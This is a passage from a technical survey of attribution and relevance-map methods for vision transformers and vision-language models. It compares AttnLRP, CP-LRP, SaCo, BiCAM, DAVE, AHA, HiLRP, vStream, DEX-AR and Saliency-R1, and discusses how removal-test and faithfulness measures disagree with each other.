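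Achtibat and colleagues would expect a low figure because they assign part of the relevance to the softmax's bias. Whether the missing 0.71 is a fault depends on what that bias contains. They say it includes the error of the linear approximation as well as the constant part of the softmax.

In the two-patch example, AttnLRP retains 0.489 of 1.2, or 41%, and the bias absorbs the other 0.711. If both scores were zero, the weights would be equal and the output would be 1.5, and the attention weights' half of that is 0.75. This constant part differs from 0.711 by an approximation error of about 0.04, so it accounts for nearly all the missing relevance. In a real network the error could be much larger, and a retained share of 0.29 doesn't show how much of the rest comes from the constant part and how much from the error.

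Another weakness of the softmax rule is that adding the same number to all scores can change their individual relevance, even though the attention weights and the total relevance stay the same. This happens because the rule multiplies by the scores themselves. If the scores in the example were 2.39 and 1 instead of 1.39 and 0, the model's output would be identical, but the first score's relevance would change from −0.111 to −0.191 and the second's from 0 to 0.08. The sum would still be −0.111.

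### Comparison with leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the matrix-product and softmax rules by comparing relevance with leave-one-out scores, which depend only on the model's outputs.

They first proved that AttnLRP's product rule can give two maps for the same function. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the product is 24 in whatever order we multiply:

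| | First input (2) | Second input (3) | Third input (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, computed as (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Relevance, computed as 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The repeated halving causes this. The general rule of Achtibat et al. divides a product's relevance equally among its $N$ factors, so applying it to all three inputs at once would give each 8. You et al. similarly suggest propagating relevance through larger blocks of the attention mechanism in one step.

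To test the effect on real images, they built a small digit classifier with attention but no softmax. Without the softmax, queries, keys and values can be multiplied in either order. The two orders gave identical outputs, but their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79. The maps' correlation with leave-one-out scores was about 0.07 for one order and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave the same map for both orders, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so a method that doesn't depend on the order of computation can still disagree with leave-one-out. In standard attention, the softmax prevents this reordering, and the team only suggests that a similar problem may exist there.

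They compared how AttnLRP and CP-LRP handle the softmax, using BERT models that classify film reviews from SST (short texts) and IMDB (longer texts). The last column gives the gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first results.

| Texts | Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Gap in removal test (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
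| | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| | CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on SST, but only marginally better on IMDB. When You and colleagues replaced AttnLRP's rule with CP-LRP's in individual layers, agreement improved most in the middle and later layers. They suggest two possible causes for the difference. A softmax still gives every token some weight when the scores are equal, and a linear approximation may miss the effect of removing a token when the scores are large but similar. The first cause seems to apply less to AttnLRP, because its rule multiplies by the score and so assigns no relevance to a score of zero.

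The removal test results don't match the correlations with leave-one-out. AttnLRP is ahead on SST, where its correlation is much lower, and CP-LRP is ahead on IMDB. Leave-one-out comes last of the three on both datasets. Removing one word at a time misses words that can replace each other, which are common in long reviews. Leave-one-out is therefore a poor standard for judging how a map ranks many words or patches together.

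The disagreement also depends on the model. Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP clearly better than CP-LRP on IMDB reviews with Llama 2, while You and colleagues found the opposite with BERT. The BERT study didn't include a vision transformer. On ViT-B/16, the two methods were almost equal once both used the γ rule.

### What a conserved total guarantees

A match between a map's total and the target score is weak evidence of faithfulness on its own. Any map with a nonzero total can be made to match by multiplying all its scores by one number. If that number is positive, the order of the patches doesn't change, so a removal test gives the same result.

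Conserving relevance in every layer is a stricter requirement, and it can affect how the map ranks tokens. In a transformer layer, relevance returns to a token through both the skip connection and the normalised branch. If the branch's relevance sums to zero, the map misrepresents how much the attention step or the MLP contributed relative to the skip connection. This may be why fixing the denominator helped so much on film reviews.

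Even then, conservation doesn't determine how to divide the total, as Montavon and colleagues had shown in 2015. Both divisions of 24 above conserve relevance. CP-LRP's map of the two patches does too, yet it gives the higher rank to the patch whose removal would raise the output.

A map that conserves total relevance also cannot generally match the effects of removal. Removing any one of the three factors lowers the output by 24, so the three effects add up to 72. A method that divides a fixed total must split such joint contributions by some convention, such as the equal shares of the Shapley value.

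Conservation helps detect errors in an implementation, as the totals of 0.00 and 3.08 show. When the relevance adds up to the logit, the scores also have a unit, so a patch with 30% of the total in one photograph can be compared with a patch that has 5% in another. This isn't possible when each map has its own arbitrary scale. But the percentage depends on the rules as well as on the model. In the two-patch example, patch 1 has 67% of the output's relevance under CP-LRP and 29% under AttnLRP.

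## Which maps pass on image classifiers, and where the tests disagree, 2024–2026

A removal test uses only the order of the patches. Two maps that rank the patches alike get the same result, even if one gives a dog's head 90% of the relevance and the other gives it 12%. A reader would draw very different conclusions from those two maps. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind *Patch Ranking*, therefore tested whether patches with larger scores have larger effects in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*.

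### Removing one group of pixels at a time

They also objected to cumulative removal. In a photograph of an elephant, a most-relevant-first test removes the sky only after it has removed the elephant, so it can't compare the effects of the two. Their measure, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by relevance and divide them into ten groups of equal size.
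2. Add up the relevance in each group $i$ to get its score $s_i$.
3. Replace one group with the image's mean value, leave the other nine intact, and record the drop $d_i$ in the probability of the predicted class. Do this for each group.
4. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score caused at least as large a drop, count the difference between the scores as positive, and otherwise as negative.
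5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences.

With the groups numbered from the highest score down, this gives

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The coefficient lies between −1 and 1, and random maps average zero. In this invented example with three groups, two maps rank the groups identically:

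| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | SaCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | |
| Scores in map A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Scores in map B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

Both maps wrongly place group 2 above group 3. Map B loses more because it puts a larger difference between them.

SaCo uses the sizes of the scores but only the order of the effects. If the three drops were 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, both maps would score a perfect 1, and so would a map that gave group 1 nearly all the relevance. SaCo therefore doesn't test whether scores are proportional to effects. It also stays the same if we multiply all the scores by a positive number, so it can't check whether a map conserves total relevance. Because it removes each group alone, it has the same weakness as leave-one-out when parts of the image can replace each other.

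Wu and colleagues applied SaCo to ten methods on ImageNet and averaged the results over ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B. The only method not already covered in this report is ATTCAT, which combines attention with gradient-weighted token features.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
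| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| CP-LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

The two methods by Chefer and colleagues score highest with ten groups, though ATTCAT scores almost as high as the better of the two when the groups are smaller. Gradients account for most of the lead. Adding them to last-layer attention raised the coefficient from 0.184 to 0.378, while combining all the layers without gradients raised it only to 0.245.

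In Wu and colleagues' evaluation, CP-LRP scores barely above chance, although it was designed to conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues had found that it performed about as well as the 2021 method on ViT-B/16 under the ε rule, and far better under the γ rule. If Wu and colleagues used the original form without γ, noisy gradients may explain part of its low score, but its standing still differs between the two evaluations.

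### Why random maps sometimes did well

Wu and colleagues compared SaCo with four established removal measures. SaCo's rankings had correlations of 0.18 to 0.22 with those of the four measures, which had an average correlation of 0.48 with each other. This is weak evidence that SaCo measures something the other four don't, because a noisy measure would also correlate weakly with them.

More worryingly, random maps sometimes beat Partial LRP, ATTCAT and the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues on the established measures. In a photograph of a linnet, replacing the 30% of pixels ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the ranking came from the 2020 method, raw attention or random numbers.

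This probably has to do with removing pixels instead of patches. Removing pixels in random order damages all 196 patches, so the model no longer has an intact one. Covert and colleagues removed whole patches from the images they gave to a classifier that they had fine-tuned on partial images, and the most-relevant-first test easily separated the 2020 method from a random order.

Scattered damage may also explain why integrated gradients was the best method on all three datasets when Wu and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first, but the worst when they removed the least relevant first. Its maps score single pixels and tend to be noisy, so removing pixels from either end of its ranking would damage most patches early. That helps the method in the first test and hurts it in the second.

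Four of the five researchers who developed SaCo also introduced a mapping method that year in *Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024), and supported it with segmentation and removal tests.

### BiCAM: keeping the negative scores

BiCAM, which Su and Luo (2026) introduced in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keeps the negative scores that many other methods set to zero. For patch $j$ in one layer, it computes

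$$M_j = \sum_h \alpha_{hj} \left(v_{hj} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_h}\right)$$

where $\alpha_{hj}$ is the attention that [CLS] gives to the patch in head $h$, $v_{hj}$ is the patch's value vector, $o_h$ is the head's output for [CLS], and $y$ is the class logit. By the chain rule, this is almost the product of attention and gradient that Chefer and colleagues used in 2021. BiCAM leaves the negative products in, softens the attention weights by halving the scores before the softmax, and adds up the last eight of the twelve layers instead of multiplying matrices.

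Su and Luo zeroed the 196 patches of each photograph one by one, in both orders, and averaged the area under the accuracy curve over five random seeds. They used photographs from ImageNet, as well as photographs from VOC and COCO that contain objects of two classes. AGCAM is an earlier method that also combines attention with class gradients. Su and Luo use the name LRP for the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues.

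| Photographs | Removed first | Rollout | Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Least relevant | 0.4739 | 0.5140 | 0.5298 | 0.5478 |
| | Most relevant | 0.2053 | 0.1736 | 0.1607 | 0.1654 |
| VOC, two classes | Least relevant | 0.8623 | 0.9231 | 0.9280 | 0.9313 |
| | Most relevant | 0.7142 | 0.5201 | 0.5010 | 0.4686 |
| COCO, two classes | Least relevant | 0.8856 | 0.9307 | 0.9376 | 0.9407 |
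| | Most relevant | 0.7052 | 0.5327 | 0.5235 | 0.4997 |

BiCAM does best in every comparison except removing the most relevant patches first on ImageNet, where AGCAM does slightly better. The difference in score between removing the most relevant patches first and removing them last is 0.38 for BiCAM and 0.27 for rollout on ImageNet, but 0.46 and 0.15 on VOC. Rollout falls further behind on photographs with two classes because its maps don't distinguish between the classes.

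The comparison has no control in which patches are removed in random order. On VOC and COCO, the three gradient-based methods score within 0.01 of each other when the least relevant patches are removed first.

Su and Luo's choice of settings also shows that a more faithful map can be less plausible. On VOC, using all twelve layers raised the difference between the two removal orders from 0.463 to 0.475, and softening the attention raised it further, to 0.490. Su and Luo used neither setting for their published maps, because intersection over union with the object outlines fell from 0.370 to 0.284 and 0.206, respectively.

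### DAVE: averaging over altered copies

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, start from the observation that a transformer layer multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix that itself depends on the input. If $L(X)$ is this matrix and $B$ the bias, then

$$F(X) = L(X)\,X + B, \qquad \text{gradient} = L(X) + \text{the effect of changes in } L$$

DAVE drops the second part of the gradient by holding the attention weights, normalisation statistics and activation gates constant, much as CP-LRP does.

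DAVE's new step is averaging. It makes 50 copies of the image, flips, rotates or shifts them slightly, and adds noise. It then computes $L$ for each copy, reverses the shift or rotation, averages the results, and multiplies the average by the original image. The averaging suppresses the grid patterns and noise that spoil pixel-level maps of vision transformers.

In their removal test, Wróbel and colleagues set pixels to zero, starting with the least relevant, and tracked the probability of the target class. DAVE had the flattest curve on both ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16. Because the test removes pixels only in this order, the result is evidence only of sufficiency. The test also favours smooth maps, because patches in a connected highlighted region stay intact until late in the test, whereas with a noisy map they lose pixels early.

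Wróbel and colleagues also used two localisation tests. In the first, they put four photographs of different classes in a 2×2 grid and measured how much of a class's positive relevance fell on the right photograph. In the second, they measured how much fell inside the box around the object in a single photograph. On ViT-B/16, the older methods change places:

| Method | Right photograph in the grid | Inside the object's box |
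|---|---|---|
| DAVE | 60.2% | 78.6% |
| AttnLRP | 58.4% | 60.8% |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | 55.0% | 80.8% |
| LeGrad | 47.7% | 80.1% |

LeGrad sums the gradients of the attention weights across layers. It puts most of its relevance on the object when an image contains only one, but it distinguishes poorly between classes. AttnLRP separates classes better but puts much more relevance on the background. That background relevance is an error only if the model did not use the background, and neither test can establish whether it did.

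### Training a map on the removal score

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a second network to produce maps for a given classifier. Their method, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), uses the deletion and insertion scores from RISE as its training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{deletion AUC} - \text{insertion AUC}$$

A small additional term discourages isolated bright pixels. Sorting pixels has no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged. AHA therefore replaces the strict order with a soft one, in which a region can be partly first and partly second, so the error can pass back from the classifier to the network that makes the map.

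After training, the network needs only one pass per image. Users can also refine a map by training for a few more steps on the test image, using the same deletion and insertion scores as the objective.

Schinagl and colleagues tested maps for the predicted class on the ImageNet validation photographs and averaged the results over three replacements: black, the dataset's average colour and blur. They also multiplied each photograph by its map, scaled from 0 to 1, and measured how much of the class score was lost. These are the results for ViT-B/16:

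| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Score lost (lower is better) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 12.5% | 0.547 s |
| AHA, one pass | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 15.9% | 0.016 s |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 11.2% | 1.167 s |
| MDA | 0.1556 | 0.6112 | 48.7% | 13.645 s |
| LeGrad | 0.1666 | 0.5666 | 20.4% | 0.006 s |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1857 | 0.5544 | 22.9% | 0.251 s |
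| Grad-CAM | 0.2858 | 0.4982 | 84.3% | 0.014 s |

TIS removes sets of tokens and measures the effect, while MDA searches for the best removal order for each image separately. MDA optimises deletion and insertion directly and does well on both. But it loses nearly half the class score in the third test, which depends on the sizes of the map's scores as well as their order. TIS does best on that test, ahead even of the refined version of AHA.

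A good deletion score means less for AHA than for a method that never used the score. For the one-pass version, it still shows that the network can predict which removals make this classifier fail, because Schinagl and colleagues tested the network on photographs outside its training set. But a classifier can fail because it loses its evidence or because the altered image confuses it, and the training objective rewards both. Schinagl and colleagues were aware of this risk and trained on regions of varying size and position so that the network couldn't exploit weaknesses at the level of single pixels.

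After refinement, the score mainly measures how well the optimisation worked, because AHA optimised the same quantity on the same image. The score is useful as a benchmark of what is possible. If some removal order reaches 0.1215, a map that scores 0.1666 does not rank the patches in the order that makes the classifier fail fastest.

The sharp outlines in AHA's maps are also weak evidence about the classifier. The mapping network gets its image features from DINOv3, a separate vision model, so it could trace an impala's head even if the classifier had no precise representation of the head's edge.

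There is still a theoretical case for training on the measure of interest. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models, cites a 2024 impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. The theorem shows that some methods, including integrated gradients, can fail to beat random guessing about how a model responds to local changes in its input. It applies to methods that are both complete, meaning the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, and linear, meaning the map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended optimising directly for the task.

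That advice helps only if the chosen measure is right. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are proxies whose results depend on what replaces the removed pixels. They report that other measures, including ROAD and a segmentation benchmark, also favour AHA.

### Fourteen earlier methods on ten architectures

The tests so far mostly used plain vision transformers. Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with 14 earlier methods on two convolutional networks and eight transformers of different designs. In the Pointing Game, a map succeeds if its brightest pixel lies on the object. These are the shares of successful maps for some of the methods on the eight transformers, from 100 images each:

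| Model | HiLRP | AttnLRP | LIME | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Swin-B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.00 | – |
| PVT-v2 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 | – |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.70 | – |
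| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.55 | – |
| MaxViT-S | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 | – |

Nishankar and colleagues concluded that no earlier method is reliable on every family of architectures. This is clearly true of rollout, which works on only two of the models, and of Grad-CAM, which does worse on EfficientViT-B2 than a randomly placed point. The conclusion is less convincing for LIME, which never falls below 0.80, while HiLRP falls to 0.70 on ViT-B. HiLRP has the highest average on the transformers (0.91, compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP and 0.86 for LIME). Nishankar and colleagues also say that HiLRP varies least between architectures, but by these figures LIME varies less.

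The Pointing Game is also too easy. The team tried the same bright spot in the centre of every photograph, and it scored higher than every real method on average precision and intersection over union. The objects in these photographs are large and central, so a map can do well on such measures without containing any information about the model.

Faithfulness Correlation, a common removal-based measure, gave no clear ranking either. It hides random sets of pixels and correlates the relevance of each set with the resulting fall in the model's output. Across 118 combinations of model and method, average scores ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while the typical spread between images was 0.23. Nishankar and colleagues called the differences indistinguishable from noise.

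That overstates the case, because an average varies much less than single images do. With 100 images, the standard error is about 0.23/√100 = 0.023, so an average of 0.085 is 3.7 standard errors above zero. Even the largest of 118 averages would rarely be that high by chance. Still, a correlation of 0.085 is too small to recommend a map. BiCAM's results with patches removed in order show that this measure's failure doesn't extend to every removal test.

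### Conservation and Shapley agreement

Nishankar and colleagues proposed two other criteria. The first is conservation of the logit, and the second is agreement with Shapley values. To estimate these, they divide the image into segments and add the segments in 64 random orders $\pi$:

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{1}{64} \sum_{\pi} \left[ f(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of segments that come before segment $i$ in order $\pi$, and $f$ is the model's output when only the listed segments are visible. Agreement is the rank correlation between these values and the map's scores for the segments. The results come from 50 images per model:

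| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |

The confidence intervals are about ±0.06, so HiLRP's lead over Grad-CAM is clear only on EfficientViT-B2. The comparison leaves out AttnLRP, which has the second-highest average on the transformers in the Pointing Game.

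Nishankar and colleagues could be criticized for rejecting the usual measures and adopting criteria that suit their own method. This objection is strong for conservation, because they designed HiLRP's rules to conserve relevance, while Grad-CAM and LIME were never meant to add up to the logit. HiLRP's totals range from 0.13 to 0.77 of the logit, so its maps pass only if conservation is taken to mean a total that is neither zero nor inflated.

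Shapley agreement is a fairer criterion because it doesn't use HiLRP's rules. But it depends on hiding parts of the image and rerunning the model, so missingness bias can affect it as it affects other removal tests. HiLRP also uses a special γ setting for the convolutional layers of EfficientViT, the family on which it has its clearest lead.

### Scores from different tests

The removal tests from 2024 to 2026 differ in almost every respect:

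| Test | What it removes | Replacement | Order | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Tenths of the pixels | Image mean | Each group alone | Class probability |
| Su and Luo | Patches | Zeros | Both | Accuracy |
| Wróbel and colleagues | Pixels | Zeros | Least relevant first | Class probability |
| Schinagl and colleagues | Pixels | Average over black, mean colour and blur | Both | Probability and accuracy |

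Setting pixels to zero makes them black if done before the usual colour normalisation, but close to the average colour if done afterwards.

These differences can be larger than the differences between methods. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, the area under the accuracy curve when the least relevant pixels are removed first is 41.5% in the tests by Chefer and colleagues and 57.9% in those by Schinagl and colleagues. This 16.4-point gap is larger than the 12.6 points between the best and worst methods in the first set of tests. When the most relevant pixels are removed first, however, Grad-CAM's two results are almost the same, at 34.1% and 33.5%, so no fixed correction would convert one set of figures into the other.

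BiCAM's ImageNet result of 0.5478 is likewise only 0.6 points above the 54.16% that Chefer and colleagues reported for their own method in 2020. When Su and Luo measured both methods the same way, BiCAM led by 3.4 points. The 0.5478 also can't be compared with the 0.7378 that the refined version of AHA reached when Schinagl and colleagues measured accuracy, because blur leaves some of the removed content in the image.

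The methods' ranking is more stable than their scores, but it can also change. The 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues beats rollout in the least-relevant-first tests on ImageNet, VOC and COCO, but Nalmpantis and colleagues found rollout slightly ahead on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

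## Relevancy maps for models that write answers about images, 2025–2026

An image classifier computes all its logits at once, and a map explains one of them. A vision-language model writes its answer one token at a time, so each token has its own target score and its own map.

### One target score for each word

Suppose we show a model a photo of a street and ask what the driver should do. It writes, "The sign is red and octagonal, so the driver should stop." The word "octagonal" probably depends on the pixels of the sign. But when the model generates "stop", the words "red and octagonal" are already in its context and may be enough to predict "stop" without the image.

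A map of the image's direct influence on "stop" could therefore be almost empty, because it shows only what the image still adds once the earlier words are fixed. A map that follows the relevance back through "octagonal" would highlight the sign, since it shows where the content of the earlier words came from.

The choice between explaining the whole answer and explaining only its last word also affects removal tests. Most of these tests keep the written answer fixed and measure how its probability changes as parts of the image are removed. This works for the whole answer, because its log-probability includes the terms for "red" and "octagonal". Testing only the last word can mislead, because the earlier words still describe the sign after it has been removed from the image.

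A further problem is that attention in vision encoders often concentrates on a few uninformative tokens, as Takezoe and colleagues found. If the language model attends to the same few visual tokens whatever the question, those tokens will be bright in the raw attention map of every word.

### Removing pixels and removing visual tokens

We can test whether the answer depends on what the photograph shows in one place by changing the pixels there and running the vision encoder again. To test whether it depends on the vectors that the encoder produced for that place, we leave the photograph intact and hide the corresponding visual tokens from the language model.

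The results can differ in both directions, so a map can be faithful to the visual tokens but wrong about the pixels. Hiding the tokens over a dog's head may leave the answer unchanged, because the encoder has already mixed information across tokens. Hiding a token over empty sky may damage the answer, even though the sky is irrelevant, if the encoder has stored information about the whole scene in that token.

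Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, hide visual tokens. They divide the image into regions of similar content, and for one region at a time they mask the attention to its tokens before the softmax, in every layer and head. The effect of region $k$ on the token $y_t$ is the fall in log-probability:

$$\Delta_k(t) = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x \text{ without region } k, y_{<t})$$

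Here $x$ is the image and question, and $y_{<t}$ is the text already written. The effect on a sentence is the sum of the effects on its tokens.

Measuring these effects directly would take too long for reasoning of several thousand tokens, so Kang and colleagues' method, vStream, learns to predict them. For each head in each layer, it averages the attention from a sentence to a region, then combines the averages using one learned weight per head. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads needs 1,152 weights. Kang and colleagues trained them on 2,000 examples in about four and a half hours on one GPU.

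vStream was tested on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with tasks in mathematics, science, documents, code and general images. In the table, LDS measures how well a map predicts the effects of removing image regions, and the top-5 drop measures how far the output falls when the highest-ranked regions are removed. TAM is an earlier method for vision-language models that is meant to subtract the influence of the preceding words.

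| Method | LDS (higher is better) | Top-5 drop (higher is better) | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Raw attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| *Random* | *0.31* | *0.10* | *0.010* |

AttnLRP comes very close to vStream on LDS, although Kang and colleagues trained vStream on the kind of removal that the test uses. Raw attention does only slightly better than random scores. The attention weights contain the necessary information, since vStream scores the regions from them alone, but a plain average over the heads loses most of it.

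Random scores reach a surprisingly high LDS of 0.31, perhaps because large regions collect more of any score and also matter more to the answer. As in AHA's maps, the finest detail comes from DINOv3, which determines the regions' borders and how each region's score is divided among its patches.

### DEX-AR: gradients for each word

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, compute a map for each word from gradients and then combine the maps into one for the whole answer. For one word, the method works as follows:

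1. In each layer, take the vector at the current position and multiply it by the model's output matrix, as if this layer were the last. The result is an intermediate logit for the word the model chose.
2. Compute the gradient of this logit with respect to the attention weights of the same layer, and keep the gradients for attention from the current position.
3. Give each head a weight, which is its largest gradient on a visual token minus its largest gradient on a text token. If the difference is negative, set the weight to zero.
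4. Multiply each head's gradients on the visual tokens by the head's weight, add up the results over all heads and layers, and rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

The rescaling makes the map for "the" as bright as the map for "dog", so DEX-AR also gives each word a weight when it combines the maps. The weight is the largest visual gradient in any head minus the largest text gradient, or zero if that is negative. If the two gradients are 0.9 and 0.4 for "dog" and 0.1 and 0.7 for "the", then "dog" has a weight of 0.5 and "the" has a weight of 0.

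Bousselham and colleagues tested this filter with answers built from a template, such as "I see a dog as well as a chair". Filtering both heads and words raised the ratio of object-word relevance to filler-word relevance from 9.16 to 96.12. But short words sometimes depend on the image, as "on" and "under" do in a sentence about a cat and a table, and a filter that removed them would hide that dependence.

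Unlike the methods of Chefer and colleagues, DEX-AR does not multiply the gradient by the attention weight. A patch can therefore score highly because more attention to it would raise the logit, even if the model gives it almost no attention. The method also counts only what the current position takes directly from the image, so it would miss information that reaches "stop" from the sign through "octagonal".

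For the removal test, Bousselham and colleagues replaced up to 90% of the pixels with the dataset's mean colour and measured the perplexity of the correct answer, which is higher when the model finds the answer less likely. They divided the result by its value for the intact image and calculated the area under the curve. These are the results for 5,000 ImageNet photographs on three models:

| Model | Removed first | Raw attention | Rollout | Chefer and colleagues (2021) | DEX-AR |
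|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | Most relevant (higher is better) | 11.47 | 6.13 | 11.15 | 18.10 |
| | Least relevant (lower is better) | 4.36 | 3.12 | 4.07 | 2.48 |
| PaliGemma | Most relevant | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.71 | 2.71 |
| | Least relevant | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.44 | 0.90 |
| Florence-2 | Most relevant | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| | Least relevant | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

DEX-AR does best in every row. But an output that did not change would score 0.9, because the curve would stay at 1 from 0% to 90%. All the Florence-2 scores are below 0.9, so on average the correct answer became more likely as pixels were removed, even when the most relevant ones were removed first.

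On 1,000 questions from VQAv2, all eight methods tested on LLaVA-1.5 scored between 0.88 and 0.93 when the most relevant pixels were removed first. Removing those pixels hardly affected the correct answers, so this test provides little evidence for any of the maps. The large numbers for BakLLaVA also call for caution because a few photographs can dominate the average. The published formula takes the exponential of perplexity, which is already an exponential.

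### Saliency-R1: direct contributions to a word's logit

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, wanted a map that was quick enough to compute during training. Their method needs no gradients. Because of the skip connections, a token's final vector is the sum of its starting embedding and the outputs of all MLPs and attention heads, and each head's output is itself a sum over tokens. The part that came directly from token $p$ contributes this much to the logit of word $w$:

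$$c_p = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \alpha_p^{l,h}\,\left(W_o^{l,h}\, W_v^{l,h}\, z_p^{l-1}\right) \cdot e_w$$

Here $\alpha_p^{l,h}$ is the attention that the current position gives to token $p$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $z_p^{l-1}$ is the token's vector before that layer. The two matrices turn this vector into what the head passes on, and $e_w$ is the output matrix's column for word $w$. The map keeps only the positive contributions of the visual tokens.

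A visual token that receives a lot of attention but passes on nothing related to the word therefore gets a low score. The formula omits everything that reaches the word through an MLP or another token. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based or removal-based maps may be more faithful.

They add a second step for models that reason before answering. In each head, they multiply the attention from the reasoning tokens to the image by the attention from the answer to the reasoning tokens, and use the product in place of $\alpha$. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic. Information can't take both steps in one layer, because what a reasoning token receives from the image in layer 10 is available to the answer only from layer 11 onwards.

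They ran deletion and insertion tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 1,000 images from each of three datasets. For insertion, they started from a blank canvas. The output is the average log-likelihood of the model's own response, scaled so that the blank image scores 0 and the intact image scores 100. Each cell gives the results at 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels:

| Dataset | Test | Saliency-R1 | AttnLRP | TAM | Rollout |
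|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO Caption | Deletion (lower is better) | 71.0 / 59.5 / 50.3 | 76.4 / 64.2 / 52.9 | 83.9 / 79.3 / 73.3 | 84.8 / 71.6 / 58.5 |
| | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.1 / 14.4 / 45.2 | −0.1 / 12.1 / 45.7 | 0.0 / 23.5 / 45.2 | −0.1 / 0.0 / 38.4 |
| OpenPSG | Deletion | 71.5 / 59.3 / 49.1 | 84.6 / 71.5 / 58.5 | 82.9 / 77.0 / 69.8 | 87.8 / 73.6 / 59.3 |
| | Insertion | −2.7 / 9.2 / 35.9 | −11.8 / 3.9 / 39.7 | −3.7 / 8.4 / 30.9 | −8.4 / −2.8 / 24.4 |
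| GranDf | Deletion | 68.9 / 57.0 / 49.2 | 71.0 / 57.1 / 44.6 | 78.4 / 73.5 / 66.9 | 83.6 / 70.2 / 58.9 |
| | Insertion | −0.6 / 11.8 / 36.6 | −13.5 / −1.6 / 30.4 | 4.0 / 14.9 / 36.9 | −4.9 / 1.4 / 26.0 |

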